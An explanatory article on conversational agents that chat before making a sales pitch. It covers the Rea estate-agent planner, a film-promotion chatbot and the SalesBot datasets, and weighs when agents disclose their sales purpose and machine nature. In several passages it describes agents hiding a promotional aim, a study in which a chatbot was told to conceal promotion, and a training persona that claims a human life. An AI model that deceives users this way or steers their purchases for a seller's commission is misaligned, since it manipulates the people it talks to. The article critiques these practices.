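# Small talk and sales pitches by conversational agents, and the ethics of their timing

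## What an AI sales conversation can delay

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person, in text or speech. Examples include chatbots on shop websites, voice assistants, companion apps and general-purpose assistants that run on large language models. Some agents also have an animated body. Companies use agents to sell things, and some designers have built agents that make small talk before recommending a product, as many human salespeople do. The recommendation is the pitch, and the turn or turns that move the conversation from small talk to the pitch are the pivot.

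Making small talk before a sales pitch raises questions of honesty as well as sales technique. A person enjoying the chat may not know that a pitch is coming, that the agent works for a seller, or that the agent is a machine. Much of the disagreement about chat-first selling comes from treating these three kinds of ignorance as the same.

### Chat, tasks and the ground between them

Engineers have usually built conversational agents for one of two purposes. An open-domain agent chats about whatever comes up, and its developers want people to find it engaging. A task-oriented agent does a defined job. *Dialogue Agents 101* (2023) gives booking airline tickets, scheduling a doctor's appointment and reserving a restaurant table as typical cases. The user starts the conversation with a goal, so developers can judge the agent by whether it meets that goal.

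*SalesBot* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat-first sales conversation in which the user starts with no goal, while the agent looks for something the user wants that a business could provide and leads the talk towards a purchase or a booking. In ordinary task-oriented dialogue the user sets the purpose, but here the seller has one from the first turn and the user acquires one later, if at all.

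Work on such agents goes back to around 2000, when Bickmore and Cassell, in *Relational Agents*, described Rea, an animated estate agent whose software planned its small talk with a prospective buyer. Later designers still wrote much of the strategy by hand. Chiu and colleagues mention a 2017 system that used manual rules to steer a conversation towards a particular film through social remarks, and it covered only films. In 2022 Chiu and colleagues released the first large dataset of dialogues that move from chat to a task, which let models learn the transition from examples. *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced a revised dataset, SalesBot 2.0, in which the transition takes more than three turns on average instead of one. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) added conversations that drift into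 chat and then return to the task. By then, retailers had introduced language-model agents for ordinary shoppers. Amazon launched its assistant Rufus in 2024 and replaced it for US customers in May 2026 with Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

How many people now shop this way depends on what one counts. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, and that those visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, up from 17% more often a year earlier. People who have already discussed a product with a chatbot are probably closer to buying, which may explain some of the difference. *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026) reports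 a National Retail Federation survey in which 49% of consumers planned to use AI to help with holiday purchases, but *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping. Respondents may have differed over what counts as using AI.

None of these figures is limited to agents that chat first and sell later. Much AI shopping begins with a request from the shopper. In one use that Axios describes, a customer talks through a child's science fair project with Alexa at home and later opens the Amazon app to ask for supplies, so it is the customer who turns the conversation from chat to shopping.

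### Why sellers talk about other things first

Small talk, which marketing papers also call relational talk, is talk with a social purpose rather than a task-related one. It can still help with the task, and Bickmore and Cassell list several ways it does so in a service encounter. It eases people into a situation that might otherwise be awkward, and it lets each side find out what the other knows and can do. Strangers who agree about harmless things come to feel that they think alike. Small talk can also reveal useful information. For example, a client who mentions driving a minivan is more likely to have children, which an estate agent would like to know before choosing which homes to show.

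Bickmore and Cassell chose property sales for their system because such sales normally involve a good deal of social talk. They add that small talk matters especially in this trade because the buyer makes a large commitment and has to work with the agent for weeks or months. An estate agent must also ask about money, which carries a high face threat, meaning a risk that the listener feels intruded upon or slighted. Bickmore and Cassell give the example of a stranger in the street asking how much you have in your bank account, a question that gives less offence after some conversation.

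Sales trainers taught salesmen to delay the pitch long before anyone programmed a conversational agent to do so. In 1887, the National Cash Register Company gave its salesmen a script called the Primer. The trade magazine Selling Power describes its four steps as approach, proposition, demonstration and close. During the approach, the salesman talked about helping the owner's business and did not mention the cash register. Descriptions of the sales process have kept the "approach" as a stage. *Rapport building in authentic B2B sales interactions*, by Kaski, Niemi and Pullins, quotes one in which this stage includes a handshake, eye contact and opening small talk.

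The aim of this stage is rapport, a person's sense of ease, liking and mutual attention with a conversation partner. Kaski and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which they describe as the customer's belief that the salesperson will serve the customer's long-term interests. Rapport comes earlier and requires less, since a customer can enjoy a salesperson's company and still doubt the advice.

It is less clear that opening small talk produces rapport, even between humans. Kaski and colleagues analysed video recordings of seven first meetings between salespeople and prospective business customers, and found that the moves the salespeople initiated had little influence. The sample is small, but the meetings were real. *Rapport building in B2B sales interactions*, a separate study, divides the work into establishing, developing and leveraging rapport, and finds that only the leveraging phase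 is a good setting for talk about future business. By that account, a few remarks about the weather are not nearly enough to reach that phase. *Making a positive (or negative) first impression with small talk* reports experiments with written scenarios and a survey of a small business's customers, which showed that people who look for a communal relationship respond well to small talk, while people who want a straightforward exchange grow impatient. A seller who delays the pitch therefore risks putting off some customers.

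### Three separate delays

An agent can delay the pitch, the sales-purpose disclosure or the machine disclosure. It can delay any one of them without the others.

An estate agent who chats about the weather delays only the pitch. The client came in to look at property, knows who is selling, and expects to hear about prices soon. Rea's users were in the same position, because Bickmore and Cassell told them beforehand that Rea played an estate agent with apartments to rent. When only the pitch is delayed, the delay mostly raises questions of tact and efficiency, namely whether the person welcomes the chat and whether it is worth the time. Liking built up over ten minutes of pleasant talk might still affect the client's judgement about price, but the client can see that happening and allow for it.

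Sales-purpose disclosure means telling the person that the agent is there to sell or promote something. Until the agent discloses this or the person guesses it, the person takes the agent's questions as friendly interest and answers them accordingly. Most adults know a good deal about how others try to influence them. Marketing researchers call this persuasion knowledge, and it is of little use to people who haven't noticed that they are being sold something. A late sales-purpose disclosure therefore raises a question about consent that a late pitch does not.

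Human sellers have also held back the purpose of their visit. In the 1880s, shop clerks and bartenders resented the cash register as a slur on their honesty, and they tended to throw out any sales agent they recognised. The company responded by giving its agents a small working model in an unmarked leather case. The case got agents inside by hiding their purpose, which is different from postponing talk of it.

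A chatbot can hide its sales purpose even when it makes its pitch immediately. In the experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people asked a chatbot to help them choose an e-book, so the purpose of the conversation was to get recommendations. The researchers warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain titles. In another group, they instructed the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting them.

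Machine disclosure means telling the person that the agent is software. It is separate from sales-purpose disclosure, which concerns why the agent is talking. Someone who takes the agent for a human may credit it with sympathy or with experience of the product. Training data can encourage this mistake. In a sample dialogue from *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the agent introduces itself as a stay-at-home mother of two boys who loves to sew and enjoys hiking. This deceives nobody inside a dataset, but a deployed agent that talked the same way without machine disclosure would be building rapport by describing a life it never had, even if it had said at the start that it was selling something.

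### The mattress conversation

An invented example, the mattress conversation, includes all three delays. A user tells a chat app's agent that she has been sleeping badly. The agent replies that this sounds miserable and asks how long it has been going on. In its next turns it asks when she goes to bed, what she does when she cannot sleep, whether work is on her mind and whether she wakes with a sore back. In its sixth turn it asks how old her mattress is, and she says about ten years. The agent begins its seventh turn by remarking that mattresses of that age often sag (the pivot), then recommends a particular mattress (the pitch). She asks where to get it, and the agent gives her a purchase link in its eighth turn. The app's operator earns a commission on every mattress sold through that link.

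The example leaves open whether the mattress would suit her. If the agent recommends it for the commission, whether or not it suits her, the agent is steering her choice towards a product for the seller's benefit. It is also hard to say where the selling starts. The questions about bedtime and work pass for small talk, but those about her back and her mattress could come from a shop assistant's checklist, and she can't tell which kind she is answering.

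Either disclosure could come in the agent's first line, when the small talk turns into a sales pitch, beside the purchase link, or never. The timing determines how much she says and decides without it.

| When the disclosure comes | Sales-purpose disclosure | Machine disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| First line | She can decide whether to answer a seller's questions at all. | She knows from the start that the sympathy comes from software. |
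| Pivot (seventh turn) | She has answered six questions without knowing their purpose, but she hears the recommendation as a pitch. | She may have confided in what she took for a person, but she can weigh the recommendation as a program's output. |
| Purchase link (eighth turn) | She has heard the recommendation as advice and may have made up her mind. She has not yet paid. | She may have supposed that the adviser had slept on such a mattress. She has not yet paid. |
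| Never | She may buy without learning of the commission. | She may go on believing that somebody kept her company. |

The app could disclose that it is an AI and that it earns a commission at different times. If it stated in its first line that it is an AI but mentioned the commission only in small print beside the link, a user who had read every word up to that point would still have taken the pitch for disinterested advice. The timing of the pitch is a separate choice. The agent could recommend the mattress in its first reply without mentioning the commission. Or it could disclose both facts at the outset and then chat for six turns, which would put the user in roughly the same position as an estate agent's client. That client needs no announcement because there is a sign over the door, which a general chat app lacks.

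In 2016 the mattress company Casper ran something close to the first half of this conversation. It launched Insomnobot-3000, a text-message bot for people awake between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The bot picked out keywords in a message and chose from more than 2,000 prepared responses, according to Digiday's *Casper’s new late-night low-tech chatbot entertains insomniacs*. Refinery29's *Can’t Sleep?* (2016) lists pizza, anxiety and the user's ex among the bot's subjects. The name Insomnobot-3000 showed that it was a machine, and people who heard of it through the press coverage knew which company ran it. Gabe Whaley, whose firm Mschf worked on the bot, told Digiday that its sole purpose was "to be a friend when the rest of the world is fast asleep". It made no pitch, as The American Genius noted in *Casper’s chatbot doesn’t sell you a mattress*. But Casper's head of communications, Lindsay Kaplan,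 said that the bot helped the company tell its brand story, so it was still a promotion. If Casper had planned to disclose that purpose only when a pitch began, it would never have disclosed it.

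## How the Rea estate agent schedules small talk

Rea, the animated estate agent, mixes small talk and business in one conversation, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. Casper's bot needed no such rule because it never made a pitch. Rea's designers published the calculation it uses to choose what comes next. They set the numbers by hand, which makes Rea's behaviour unusually easy to trace.

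Justine Cassell and Timothy Bickmore built Rea at the MIT Media Lab. Rea appears life-sized on a projection screen, and the user stands in front of it and talks. Two cameras track the user's head and hands, and a microphone picks up speech. Rea replies in a synthetic voice, with gestures and facial expressions.

Cassell and Bickmore's *Negotiated Collusion* fully describes the planner, the part of the software that picks Rea's next remark. The planner runs only the first interview, in which Rea finds out what a buyer needs before showing any properties. Its goals are to learn the location, price range, size and amenities the buyer has in mind, with location and price ranked highest. It therefore times the awkward questions that come before a pitch, above all the one about money, rather than the pitch itself.

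### Three measures of closeness

The planner's model of closeness comes largely from social penetration theory, a theory in social psychology that says relationships grow as two people tell each other about themselves, starting with harmless topics and gradually reaching private ones. A relationship can grow in breadth, as they cover more topics, and in depth, as the topics become more personal. Cassell and Bickmore added solidarity, or like-mindedness, which may come from sharing a religion, a profession or a political party. They drew on a model by the linguist Jan Svennevig that also includes power and liking, but the planner does not track either.

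The software holds a fixed list of topics and a fixed list of moves. A move is one thing Rea can say, such as a question, a statement or a story. The designers gave every topic a minimum and a maximum invasiveness between 0 and 1, low for the weather and high for personal finance. The planner then calculates three numbers, each of which also runs from 0 to 1:

- familiarity depth = the highest minimum invasiveness among the topics raised so far ÷ the highest maximum invasiveness among all topics on the list
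- familiarity breadth = the number of topics already discussed ÷ the number of topics on the list
- solidarity = the number of moves Rea has made ÷ the number of moves on the list

The solidarity formula counts Rea's moves rather than measuring like-mindedness. The designers would have preferred to compare the user's values and beliefs with the agent's, but the software had no way to learn the user's. They used the count because researchers had observed that solidarity tends to go with frequent contact, though Cassell and Bickmore acknowledge that contact does not necessarily cause solidarity. Asking whether one bathroom is enough therefore adds exactly as much solidarity as telling a joke. The values printed beside Rea's dialogues fit a list of 30 moves, which would make each move worth about 0.03.

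None of the three numbers can fall during a conversation. In the doctoral thesis *Relational Agents: Effecting Change through Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore (2003) assumes that nothing Rea does can reduce the level of familiarity it has already reached. A user who takes offence at a question still counts as closer to Rea afterwards than before.

The planner also makes very little use of what users say. Rea leads the whole interview, and after many small-talk moves the software ignores the content of the reply and continues as long as the user says something. A few answers do affect what comes next, such as when a user confirms being one of the laboratory's sponsors and Rea asks about the last sponsors' meeting. But familiarity depth rises whenever Rea brings up a more personal topic, even if the user reveals nothing in return. Social penetration theory, by contrast, describes an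 exchange in which one person's disclosure tends to draw out a similar one from the other, and Moon's experiments found something like this between people and computers.

Cassell and Bickmore concede that ignoring replies may look like the opposite of modelling the user. They argue that much human small talk works similarly, and that the close timing of the turns matters more than their content. This is plausible for remarks about the weather, but it fits less well with the conversation they use to introduce their work, in which a human estate agent guesses from two clients' names that they are married. The clients say they are newlyweds and expecting a baby in May. She congratulates them, asks about the due date, and then asks whether they want the house before the child arrives. From a few friendly questions, she has learned how large a home they need and how soon they will buy.

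Rea's small talk starts from topics that anyone standing in front of the screen would recognise, such as the weather, Boston, the laboratory and the microphone. The planner does not add to these topics as the user reveals more about themselves. The small talk mostly serves to make later questions less awkward.

### The cost of asking too soon

The planner needs the closeness measures to estimate face threat. The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" for the social value that people claim for themselves in an encounter. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided face into a desire for esteem and a desire for autonomy. They argued that the threat in a remark depends on its kind, the power one speaker has over the other, and the social distance between them. Asking for information threatens the listener more than giving it does, and a rejection is more threatening than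 either.

Cassell and Bickmore collected conversations in which estate agents and opticians dealt with their clients, and concluded that this account was incomplete. A question can be too personal for how well two people know each other. A harmless remark can also offend because it comes unexpectedly. In their example, someone tells an officemate a highly charged story about a person on the subway, and the officemate responds by offering coffee.

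The formula for the face threat of a move adds up three parts, each multiplied by a gain, which is a constant that the designers set to give that part more or less weight:

face threat = (intimacy gap × its gain) + (speech-act penalty × its gain) + (topic jump × its gain)

The intimacy gap is the minimum invasiveness of the move minus the current familiarity depth, or zero if the depth is already sufficient. The speech-act penalty is a fixed amount that differs for stories, questions and statements, and it drops to zero once solidarity reaches a set minimum. The topic jump is 0 if the move shares a topic with the current ones and 1 otherwise. Familiarity breadth is listed as an input to the formula, but the calculation doesn't use it, so covering more topics does not in itself make a question more acceptable.

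An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of a question can matter. Suppose all three gains are 1, and the question "What can you afford?" has a minimum invasiveness of 0.7. Rea could ask it after talking only about the weather, when familiarity depth is 0.1, or after remarking that Boston has become expensive, when the depth is 0.5 and solidarity has passed the minimum.

| Part of the face threat | Asked cold | Asked after the remark on Boston prices |
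|---|---|---|
| Intimacy gap | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Speech-act penalty for a question | 0.3 | 0 |
| Topic jump | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The total falls by 1.7, and 1.0 of that comes from the change of topic. With these numbers, a single remark that leads naturally to money lowers the total more than all the closeness Rea has accumulated. The real settings may have worked similarly, since Cassell and Bickmore found that Rea's conversation stayed natural only if they kept the gain on topic jumps high.

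### How the planner picks a move

A low face threat is not a sufficient reason to say something, because Rea could then talk about the weather for ever. The planner weighs face threat against the goals of the interview by means of an activation network, a design that Cassell and Bickmore adapted from the computer scientist Pattie Maes. Each possible move holds an amount of energy, and before each of Rea's turns the planner works out which move should win:

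1. Every move starts with no energy.
2. A move gains energy if it serves a goal that Rea has not yet met. The amount is the goal's priority multiplied by the share of the goal that remains unmet.
3. It gains more if its logical preconditions hold, and if its topic is one the user is bound to know about. Asking what someone is studying, for instance, makes sense only after Rea has established that the person is a student.
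4. It loses energy in proportion to its face threat.
5. Moves pass energy to other moves that would prepare the way for them.
6. The planner scales the results so that the average energy stays fixed, and compares them with a threshold. If the strongest move whose preconditions hold is above the threshold, Rea makes that move. If none is, the planner lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation.

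The threshold starts at three times the average energy and drops to a tenth of its previous value after each unsuccessful round, so Rea finds something to say within a few rounds, even when no move is especially attractive.

Rea makes small talk because its conversational moves pass energy to one another. When the question about money is too personal for the current depth, it passes energy to less personal moves that would increase the depth. When a topic would seem abrupt, moves on that topic pass energy to others that could introduce it, so talk about the weather can lead to Boston's weather and then to Boston property. A friendly remark therefore gets some of its energy from the question about money that it makes easier to ask.

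To extend the invented example, leaving aside the transfers and the scaling, suppose the unmet goal of learning the user's budget gives the question about money 2.0 units of energy, while another remark about the weather has 0.5 units and no face threat. Early on, subtracting the face threat leaves the question with 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, so Rea talks about the weather. After the remark on Boston prices, the question has 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, so Rea asks it. If the designers halve the weight the planner gives to face threat, the question has 2.0 − 0.95 = 1.05 even early on, and Rea asks it immediately.

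### Polite, brusque and chatty versions

Rea's real dialogues follow the same logic. *External Manifestations of Trustworthiness in the Interface* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2000) reproduces one with the user's replies. Rea complains about the microphone, apologises for its voice and chats about a sponsors' meeting. It asks where the user wants to live and how many bedrooms the user needs, then asks about the subway and bathrooms. Before turning to money, it remarks that Boston is more expensive than it used to be. The user answers that the San Francisco Bay Area has become much more expensive too. Rea says "Really?", which would have suited almost any answer, and asks what the user can afford. The remark about Boston adds to closeness and also brings up the subject of prices.

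A longer dialogue in *Negotiated Collusion* comes with the planner's own measurements, taken at several points in the conversation.

| Point in the conversation | Familiarity depth | Familiarity breadth | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After five moves about the weather and Boston, ending with its prices | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| After four questions about housing needs | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
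| After six moves about the laboratory and its people | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| After two questions about money and a closing line | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

In the invented example, one remark about Boston prices was enough to make the question about money acceptable. Here Rea makes that remark in its fifth move but doesn't ask about money until its sixteenth, when the depth has reached 0.70. In the last of its six moves about the laboratory, Rea mentions showing houses to students and staff, which brings the conversation back to property.

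By changing the gains, the designers could produce very different agents from the same list of moves. When they reduced the weight on closeness, Rea dropped the small talk. It asked where the user wanted to live and then, in its second move, what the user could afford, and it finished the interview in seven moves. (By the depth formula, this version should end at the same depth as the longer one, since it also asks about money, but the printed value is only 0.50.) When they reduced the importance of the task goals instead, the interview took 23 moves, and Rea made twelve remarks about the laboratory, student pranks and its own voice before asking about money. Both extremes needed very little tuning, though settings in between could take more effort.

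Bickmore and Cassell (2000), in *How about this weather?*, called the version of Rea without small talk "Impolite Rea". The name reflects an assumption built into the planner that people would rather chat a little before they discuss money. They also wrote that small talk could serve social goals, which in turn help with task goals "such as achieving a sale".

Rea signals its changes of subject. It says "so" when it first moves from small talk to business, "you know" when it goes back to chatting, and "anyway" when it returns to business, each time with a small rhythmic movement of the hand. Human speakers use these cues too, and they make the changes fairly easy to notice. In the mattress conversation, the questions led from sleep to the mattress without any such signal.

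### What people made of Rea

In 2001, Bickmore and Cassell reported a first experiment with 18 people. *Negotiated Collusion* reports results for 31 people using the same procedure, and this larger group probably includes the original 18. Most of the participants were students. The researchers asked them to play people looking for an apartment in the Boston area and randomly assigned them to a version of Rea that made small talk or one that kept to business.

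A hidden person controlled Rea, following scripts identical to the planner's output, so that speech recognition errors would not affect the comparison. Participants believed the software was running by itself. The experiment therefore shows how people reacted to the kind of conversation the planner produces, but not how well the planner handles a live one. The researchers compared small talk with none, and no group heard the same small talk at a different point in the conversation. As a result, the experiment cannot show whether bringing up money after the remark about Boston works better than bringing it up earlier.

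After the interview, Rea showed each participant two virtual apartments. The first had twice as many bedrooms as the person wanted and cost twice what they could afford, and Rea described the price as firm. The second had the right number of bedrooms and cost 50% more than the person's budget, but the price was negotiable. Participants then said how much they would pay for the second apartment. The researchers scored the answer as the share of the gap between budget and asking price that the person was willing to cover. For example, someone with a budget of $1,000 a month who would pay $1,200 for a $1,500 apartment would score 40%.

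Small talk had no significant effect on this score in either report. Bickmore and Cassell had expected people who trusted Rea more to offer more, but found no sign of this. They later suggested that trust might affect whether people think an agent's price is fair, which they had not asked about. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on price.

Extroverts trusted Rea more when it made small talk, while introverts trusted it about equally either way. With small talk, extroverts trusted Rea roughly as much as introverts did. One extrovert described small talk as a way to get comfortable with people and judge how trustworthy they were. Participants overall rated Rea as more knowledgeable and better informed when it made small talk, although the small talk showed little expertise in property.

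Introverts tended to find the businesslike version more natural and more satisfying, even though it was labelled "Impolite Rea". One participant thought his wife would have talked to Rea for much longer than he did. He described his own approach as "I come in and I shop and I get the hell out." Separately from introversion, people who often took the initiative in the conversation found Rea more engaging when it made small talk, even though Rea interrupted them the most. The researchers had expected these people to be less satisfied.

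None of these differences is strong evidence, because the researchers divided only 31 people by version and by personality, which made each group very small. They also compared many ratings, a few of which would probably differ by chance, and some of the differences they report do not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

The conversation with small talk was also longer, at 48 turns compared with 36, counting the greeting, the apartment viewings and the farewell. Twelve extra turns might make people feel closer to Rea whatever it talked about, and might tire people who dislike talking. Cassell and Bickmore acknowledge this problem but doubt that length explains everything, since it is hard to see why a longer conversation would make Rea more credible to extroverts and less credible to introverts. They add that a purely businesslike conversation of the same length would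 be difficult to write without making it more personal. Still, their planner could not have separated the effect of length from that of small talk either, because its measure of solidarity rises with every move, whatever Rea says.

A later experiment gave Bickmore and Cassell a stronger reason to doubt the result on trust. *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* reports on 58 people. Some talked to the life-sized Rea, and others spoke to it by telephone and saw only the apartments. According to Bickmore's thesis, this study extended the original one, so it is not an independent replication. The link between small talk and extroverts' trust appeared again with the life-sized Rea, but not over the telephone.

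The difference came mainly from the people who met Rea face to face and heard no small talk. In that group, introverts trusted Rea more than in the other conditions, and extroverts trusted it less. The researchers point to Rea's body language. Rea looked away before long remarks, partly to cover processing delays, and some participants found this unnatural. People who often look away can come across as introverted, and so can people who stick to business. Without small talk, Rea may therefore have seemed introverted in both speech and manner, and people tend to prefer computer characters whose personality resembles their own. On this account, small talk made Rea seem less unlike extroverts rather than building their trust.

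Bickmore and Cassell therefore wrote that their earlier conclusion "needs to be revised". Their new explanation is tentative, because the pattern it rests on narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But extroverts liked both forms of Rea more when the agent made small talk, and introverts liked both more when it did not. To use small talk well, a seller would therefore need to know which customers to use it on. Cassell and Bickmore had already suggested that an agent could find this out by asking four or five "subtle questions", though these would raise another problem if the user did not know what they were for.

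The larger study found a hint of an effect on price that was not due to small talk: extroverts offered more for the apartment when they could see Rea, and introverts offered more over the telephone. This result also fell short of statistical significance, and the researchers had trouble explaining it. They noted that the apartments were cartoon drawings and that the participants were only playing tenants, so they may not have cared much about the outcome. The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that small talk left the price unchanged. People spending their own rent money might have been harder to influence, or cared more about whether they trusted the agent.

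Cassell and Bickmore had worried early on that they were "pulling some kind of trick on users" by making software behave so much like a person. After watching children and adults use their systems, they decided that nobody was fooled, since nobody left thinking they had met a new kind of human. This addresses whether users know they are talking to a machine, and Rea's small talk supports it, since in one dialogue Rea jokes about having spent its whole life inside the laboratory. They expected some people to misuse the technique in selling, but did not believe it would get credit card numbers out of users any more successfully than a stranger in the street could. Their experiments could not test that belief, because every participant knew that Rea was playing an estate agent and none of them had money at stake.

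## How trained sales agents choose the moment to pitch

Cassell and Bickmore wrote Rea's remarks themselves and set the numbers that determine their order. This is practical for one kind of interview in one trade. An agent that might sell a film to one person and a hotel room to the next needs another way to decide when to stop chatting. Since 2017, researchers have mostly trained software to make that decision. What the software learns depends on the example conversations it gets and on what its designers reward.

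### A chatbot that promoted a film

*Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* (Yu, Black and Rudnicky, 2017) describes a chatbot that promoted the film *Captain America: Civil War*. The chatbot had eight kinds of promotional line, from asking what sort of films the user liked to suggesting that the user and chatbot see the film together. A separate component produced social remarks. Before each turn, the software chose one reply from all the available promotional lines and social remarks.

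The agent learned when to pitch through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher score. The score rose when a reply suited the conversation and when the conversation stayed on one topic, introduced new words or lasted longer. Promotional lines earned nothing in themselves. The researchers added some rules by hand, such as a heavy penalty for immediately repeating a strategy, and trained the agent with A.L.I.C.E., an older rule-based chatbot, in place of a human user.

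The researchers then recruited 150 crowdworkers, 50 for each of three versions of the agent. The version that mixed chat with promotion delivered all its promotional lines to 78% of users, compared with 23% for a version that only promoted the film. A third version, which also chatted but took only the last three turns into account, reached 70%. Users rated their engagement at 4.4 out of 5 with the mixed version and 2.3 with the promotion-only version.

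These figures show that people stayed to hear the promotion, but nobody had to buy a ticket. The promotion-only version was also a weak baseline. By the researchers' measure, only 31% of its replies suited the conversation, compared with 77% for the mixed version, because it could not respond properly when a user said something unexpected. People may have stayed with the mixed version because it could answer them, whether or not they enjoyed the small talk. Chat did not persuade everyone to stay. One user, asked about the film, replied "I am not a stupid teenager or a stupid robot" and left.

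### How SalesBot looks for an opening

The film chatbot had only one product to promote, so it didn't have to work out what the user might want, but SalesBot does. It looks for a latent wish, which Chiu and colleagues call an intent and define as something the user wants to do or would very likely do with some encouragement. The second part of the definition favors the seller, because it includes wishes that appear only after encouragement and that the seller has therefore partly created.

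SalesBot is a pipeline for writing example conversations, which developers can then use to train an agent. It works as follows:

1. Two copies of BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot, talk to each other. One plays a customer and the other a salesperson, and each has an invented personality.
2. A question-answering model reads the conversation so far and answers yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as "Is the user asking about finding attractions?" The questions cover six intents, all to do with films, music or attractions.
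3. When the answer is yes, the salesperson asks a stock question, such as whether the customer wants to find attractions to visit, and the customer replies.
4. A language model rewrites the stock question as a more natural pivot that links the customer's previous remark to the reply.
5. The conversation continues as a task-oriented dialogue. Chatbots trained for the purpose write this part, or the pipeline copies it from an existing dataset.

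The second step is the hard part. In ordinary task-oriented dialogue, a user might ask for the landmarks in Paris. Chiu and colleagues want their detector to find the same intent in the remark "I never visit France, but I heard that it is a good place." A person planning a holiday might say this, but so might someone being polite about a friend's holiday. The researchers had trained the detector on a general set of questions and answers, then on conversations in which users openly asked for things, so it had to generalize from open requests to hints. They also gave it extra training in common sense, but crowdworkers who ranked the detector's guesses on 1,500 snippets of conversation found no improvement.

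In the mattress conversation, a detector of this kind might output yes as soon as the user mentions sleeping badly. SalesBot would then begin its pitch in the next turn, while the invented agent waits until its seventh turn.

The fourth step gives the pipeline an advantage over a live salesperson, because the customer has already replied and gone along with the suggestion when the pipeline writes the final pivot. Chiu and colleagues designed every conversation to end in a completed task, so an agent trained on them gets little practice with customers who refuse. The transitions can also be odd. In one sample, a customer wants to see the museums of London, but when the salesperson asks which city to search, the customer says San Francisco.

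### What the crowdworkers thought of the timing

Chiu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate about 3,900 of these conversations, with three people reading each one. The raters believed that the salespeople were human and that their feedback would help a beginner learn to sell. They scored the pivot's timing, relevance, aggressiveness and overall quality from 1 to 5.

Chiu and colleagues report that the timing was suitable and that most overall scores were above 3, the neutral point. Raters found the transitions neutral to somewhat aggressive, so the researchers called smooth transitions an open research problem.

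These results are weak evidence of how a customer would react. The raters' instructions explained that the salesperson wanted to lead up to a recommendation gradually by chatting first, so they read every friendly remark knowing its purpose. A customer would not know this without a sales-purpose disclosure. A timing score of 4 also cannot show by itself whether SalesBot pitched too soon or too late, because it meant that the moment was good but that an earlier or later one might have been perfect.

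### SalesBot 2.0 and the longer pivot

Wen-Yu Chang and Yun-Nung Chen produced SalesBot 2.0 for *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They thought the original conversations were too abrupt and often made little sense, and found that a fifth lacked proper social talk. In one, the customer discusses a car accident and then mentions liking films, video games and books. The salesperson immediately asks, "What movie do you want to play?"

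Chang and Chen used GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, to rewrite the dataset in four steps:

1. The model finds remarks that do not fit, explains why, and revises the conversation.
2. It picks the customer's most likely intent from a list that now includes restaurants, hotels, events and transport.
3. It continues the conversation towards that intent. If the jump is too large, it first finds a topic that connects the two subjects and chats about that for several turns.
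4. It marks the first turn in which the customer openly mentions the intent. At this point an agent could hand over to a task system, meaning software that searches or makes bookings.

In the second step, the prompt requires the model to choose something from the list, with no option for "none", so every conversation in the dataset contains a sales opening, whether or not the customer provided one. In Chang and Chen's example of the pipeline, the customer talks about going to university and perhaps studying psychology, and the salesperson mentions wanting to open a sports bar. The model labels the customer's intent as finding a restaurant, although the opening came from the salesperson's remark. The salesperson soon recommends the wings at a place down the street.

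Most of the extra length in SalesBot 2.0 is in the pivot, which grew from one turn to an average of 4.55, while the chat before it rose only from 4.49 turns to 5.22. (These figures are rough, since the two averages for SalesBot 2.0 add up to 9.77 but the same table gives a total of 9.29.) An agent trained on the dataset therefore learns to spend more time on talk that is already heading for a sale, such as the questions in the mattress conversation about the user's back and the age of her mattress.

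### SalesAgent's four thoughts

Chang and Chen used the new dataset to train an agent called SalesAgent, based on a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Before each reply, SalesAgent writes a short line, which the researchers call a thought, about the state of the conversation. Each of the four possible thoughts leads to a different action.

| What SalesAgent concludes | What it does next |
|---|---|
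| The user has not hinted at any intent on the list. | Goes on chatting |
| The user has hinted at an intent. | Pivots towards that topic |
| The user has not changed the subject since the pivot. | Stays on the topic |
| The user has openly expressed the intent. | Hands over to the task system |

In one example, a user who loves cooking and reads science fiction asks whether SalesAgent has read any good books in that genre. SalesAgent concludes that the user has hinted at wanting a restaurant. It ignores the question and asks whether the user has ever been to a themed restaurant. The user says no and asks whether such places exist. SalesAgent stays on the topic for several more turns, then hands over after the user agrees that a Star Wars restaurant sounds fun and asks about fusion cuisine.

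Chang and Chen first checked whether SalesAgent's thoughts matched the labels in 500 test conversations. It chose the labelled action in 39% of turns, compared with 23% for a version trained on the original SalesBot data, and matched both the action and the intent in 32%. The labels are only another model's classifications of when to pivot, and SalesAgent had not learned to reproduce even those very well. The version trained on the older data erred towards pivoting, which it did in nearly half of all cases, while SalesAgent, trained on SalesBot 2.0, erred towards continuing to chat.

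They then ran 250 conversations between each version and simulated customers. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rated the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Trained on the original SalesBot | Trained on SalesBot 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Conversations that reached the task stage | 100% | 59.6% |
| Naturalness | 55.6 | 78.2 |
| Smoothness | 42.9 | 68.6 |
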